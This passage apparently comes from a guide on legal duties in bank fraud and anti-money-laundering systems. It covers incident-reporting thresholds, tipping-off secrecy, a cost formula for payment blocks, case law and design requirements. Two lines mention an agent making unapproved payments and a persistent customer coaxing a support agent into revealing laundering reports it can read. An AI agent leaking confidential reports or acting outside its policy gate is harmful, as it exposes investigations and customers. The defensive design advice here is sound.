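The example bank's overnight fault, which wrongly blocked 33,000 customers, would bring in calls all morning but may cross only the cost threshold. The week of missed fraud, which cost an extra $1.1 million, crosses both the cost and duration thresholds, so the bank would have to report it if it counts as a technology incident. The bank therefore needs to classify incidents by calculating whether they cross the thresholds rather than by how many people complain.

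DORA also requires contracts with technology suppliers to cover security, access for auditors and, for critical functions, notice of changes that could affect the service. This gives a bank some leverage over a provider that wants to replace an agent's model without warning.

American banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. Under the GDPR, firms have 72 hours to report most leaks of personal data. According to a National Law Review article, an agent could make unauthorised transactions without anyone breaking in, so ordinary security monitoring might not detect an incident. The system should therefore alert both the engineers and the team that handles legal reports when it finds a payment that the policy gate never approved.

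### When the bank may not say why

Suppose the example bank freezes an account because staff suspect money laundering and have reported the customer, who then asks the support agent what is wrong. Data law may entitle him to an explanation, but telling him about the report could be a crime. In Britain, the offence is called tipping off and carries up to two years in prison. American law also forbids a bank from revealing that it has reported someone.

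Secrecy generally takes priority over customers' rights to information. EU law requires member states to restrict people's right to see their data as far as necessary to protect these reports, and the duty to give reasons for refusing a payment doesn't apply where another law forbids it. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets clearer limits. It allows automated decisions but requires meaningful human intervention before a bank refuses or ends a relationship with a customer. Customers can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report to the authorities.

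The exception covers the report, so a bank shouldn't apply it to every freeze. Most of the payments the example bank stops have nothing to do with money laundering, and the bank can tell those customers why it stopped their payments. The case record therefore needs two fields, one for the internal reason and one for the text that staff or software may give the customer. The support agent should receive only the second, because a persistent customer may get the agent to reveal anything else it can read.

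The bank can also reveal its suspicion by explaining every fraud hold within seconds and saying nothing about other holds, because a money launderer can work out what the missing explanation means. To reduce this risk, the bank can send the same first message for every hold, saying that it is checking the payment and when the customer will hear more. Staff then give the specific reasons to customers who are allowed to have them. A customer who has no reasons after three days may still guess why, and no wording fully prevents that.

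An investigator should also answer any formal request for the customer's data in these cases, because an automatic export could include the report, a risk label or a log entry from the laundering model.

### When both paying and blocking can break the law

Refund rules make missed fraud expensive for a bank, while most of the cost of a wrong block falls on customers. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $1,000 and a wrong block costs it $10, for a 15-minute phone call. With *p* for the chance that a payment is fraudulent, the bank saves money by blocking whenever

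1,000 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

which is true if *p* is above about 1%. A bank that counted only its own costs would keep lowering its threshold until the last payments it blocked were 99% honest. If it shared each loss equally with the receiving bank, as in Britain, it would stop at about 2%.

Other laws limit when a bank can refuse or delay a payment. Under EU and British payment law, a bank may not refuse an authorised payment that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless another law forbids it. In the US, with some exceptions, a bank can be liable for the damage caused if it fails to make a properly instructed electronic transfer on time and in line with the account's terms.

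In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a bank must carry out a clear instruction from its own customer and isn't required to judge whether the payment is wise. Fraudsters had persuaded Mrs Philipp to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates, and she argued that her bank should have stopped the payments. The court left open whether the bank should have done more to recover the money afterwards. The later refund rule wouldn't have helped her, because it doesn't cover international payments.

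A British bank can therefore have a duty to make a payment and then owe the customer a refund for it. The British rule that permits longer delays for suspicious payments lets banks avoid this in some cases. Elsewhere, much depends on the contract. A bank that intends to hold payments automatically should say so in its terms and describe the grounds in enough detail that a court could check whether a hold met them.

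Singapore has removed some of the uncertainty for phishing. Under its framework for sharing phishing losses, a bank has to watch for accounts holding at least S$50,000 that lose more than half of their balance within 24 hours. It must then block the suspicious payment until the customer confirms it, or hold it for at least a day. A bank that fails in its duties may have to cover the loss. A written trigger like this is easy to program and test, but thieves can also read it and keep the amount they take below the threshold.

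The bank can include the customer's loss, as well as the phone call, in the cost it assigns to each wrong block, so that the threshold doesn't reflect only the bank's own incentives. At $160 per wrong block, the same formula gives a threshold of about 14%. The bank's compliance team should approve the assigned cost, because a fraud team judged only on fraud losses has an incentive to set it too low.

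### From legal duty to design requirement

| Duty | What the design needs |
|---|---|
| Monitor transactions | A written reason for each type of check, an annual review, and a person who examines a case before the bank reports a suspicion |
| Manage model risk | One inventory that includes rules and agents as well as models, with limits that someone can test and a new assessment when the system gains a new use |
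| Protect data | No input that reveals health, religion or politics unless the bank can justify it, and the same protection for an agent's notes as for other customer data |
| Explain and allow appeal | The facts behind every hold, decline and freeze, in words a customer can understand, and staff with the power to reverse the decision |
| Refund losses | Evidence from the time of the payment, a timer for each legal deadline, and automatic approval of small claims but not automatic rejection |
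| Report incidents | An automatic count of customers, money and hours affected, and a record of when the bank became aware |
| Keep laundering reports secret | Separate fields for the internal reason and the customer's message, with the support agent unable to read the first |
| Carry out valid payments | Contract terms that permit holds on stated grounds, a time limit on every hold, and a price for wrong blocks that includes the customer's loss |
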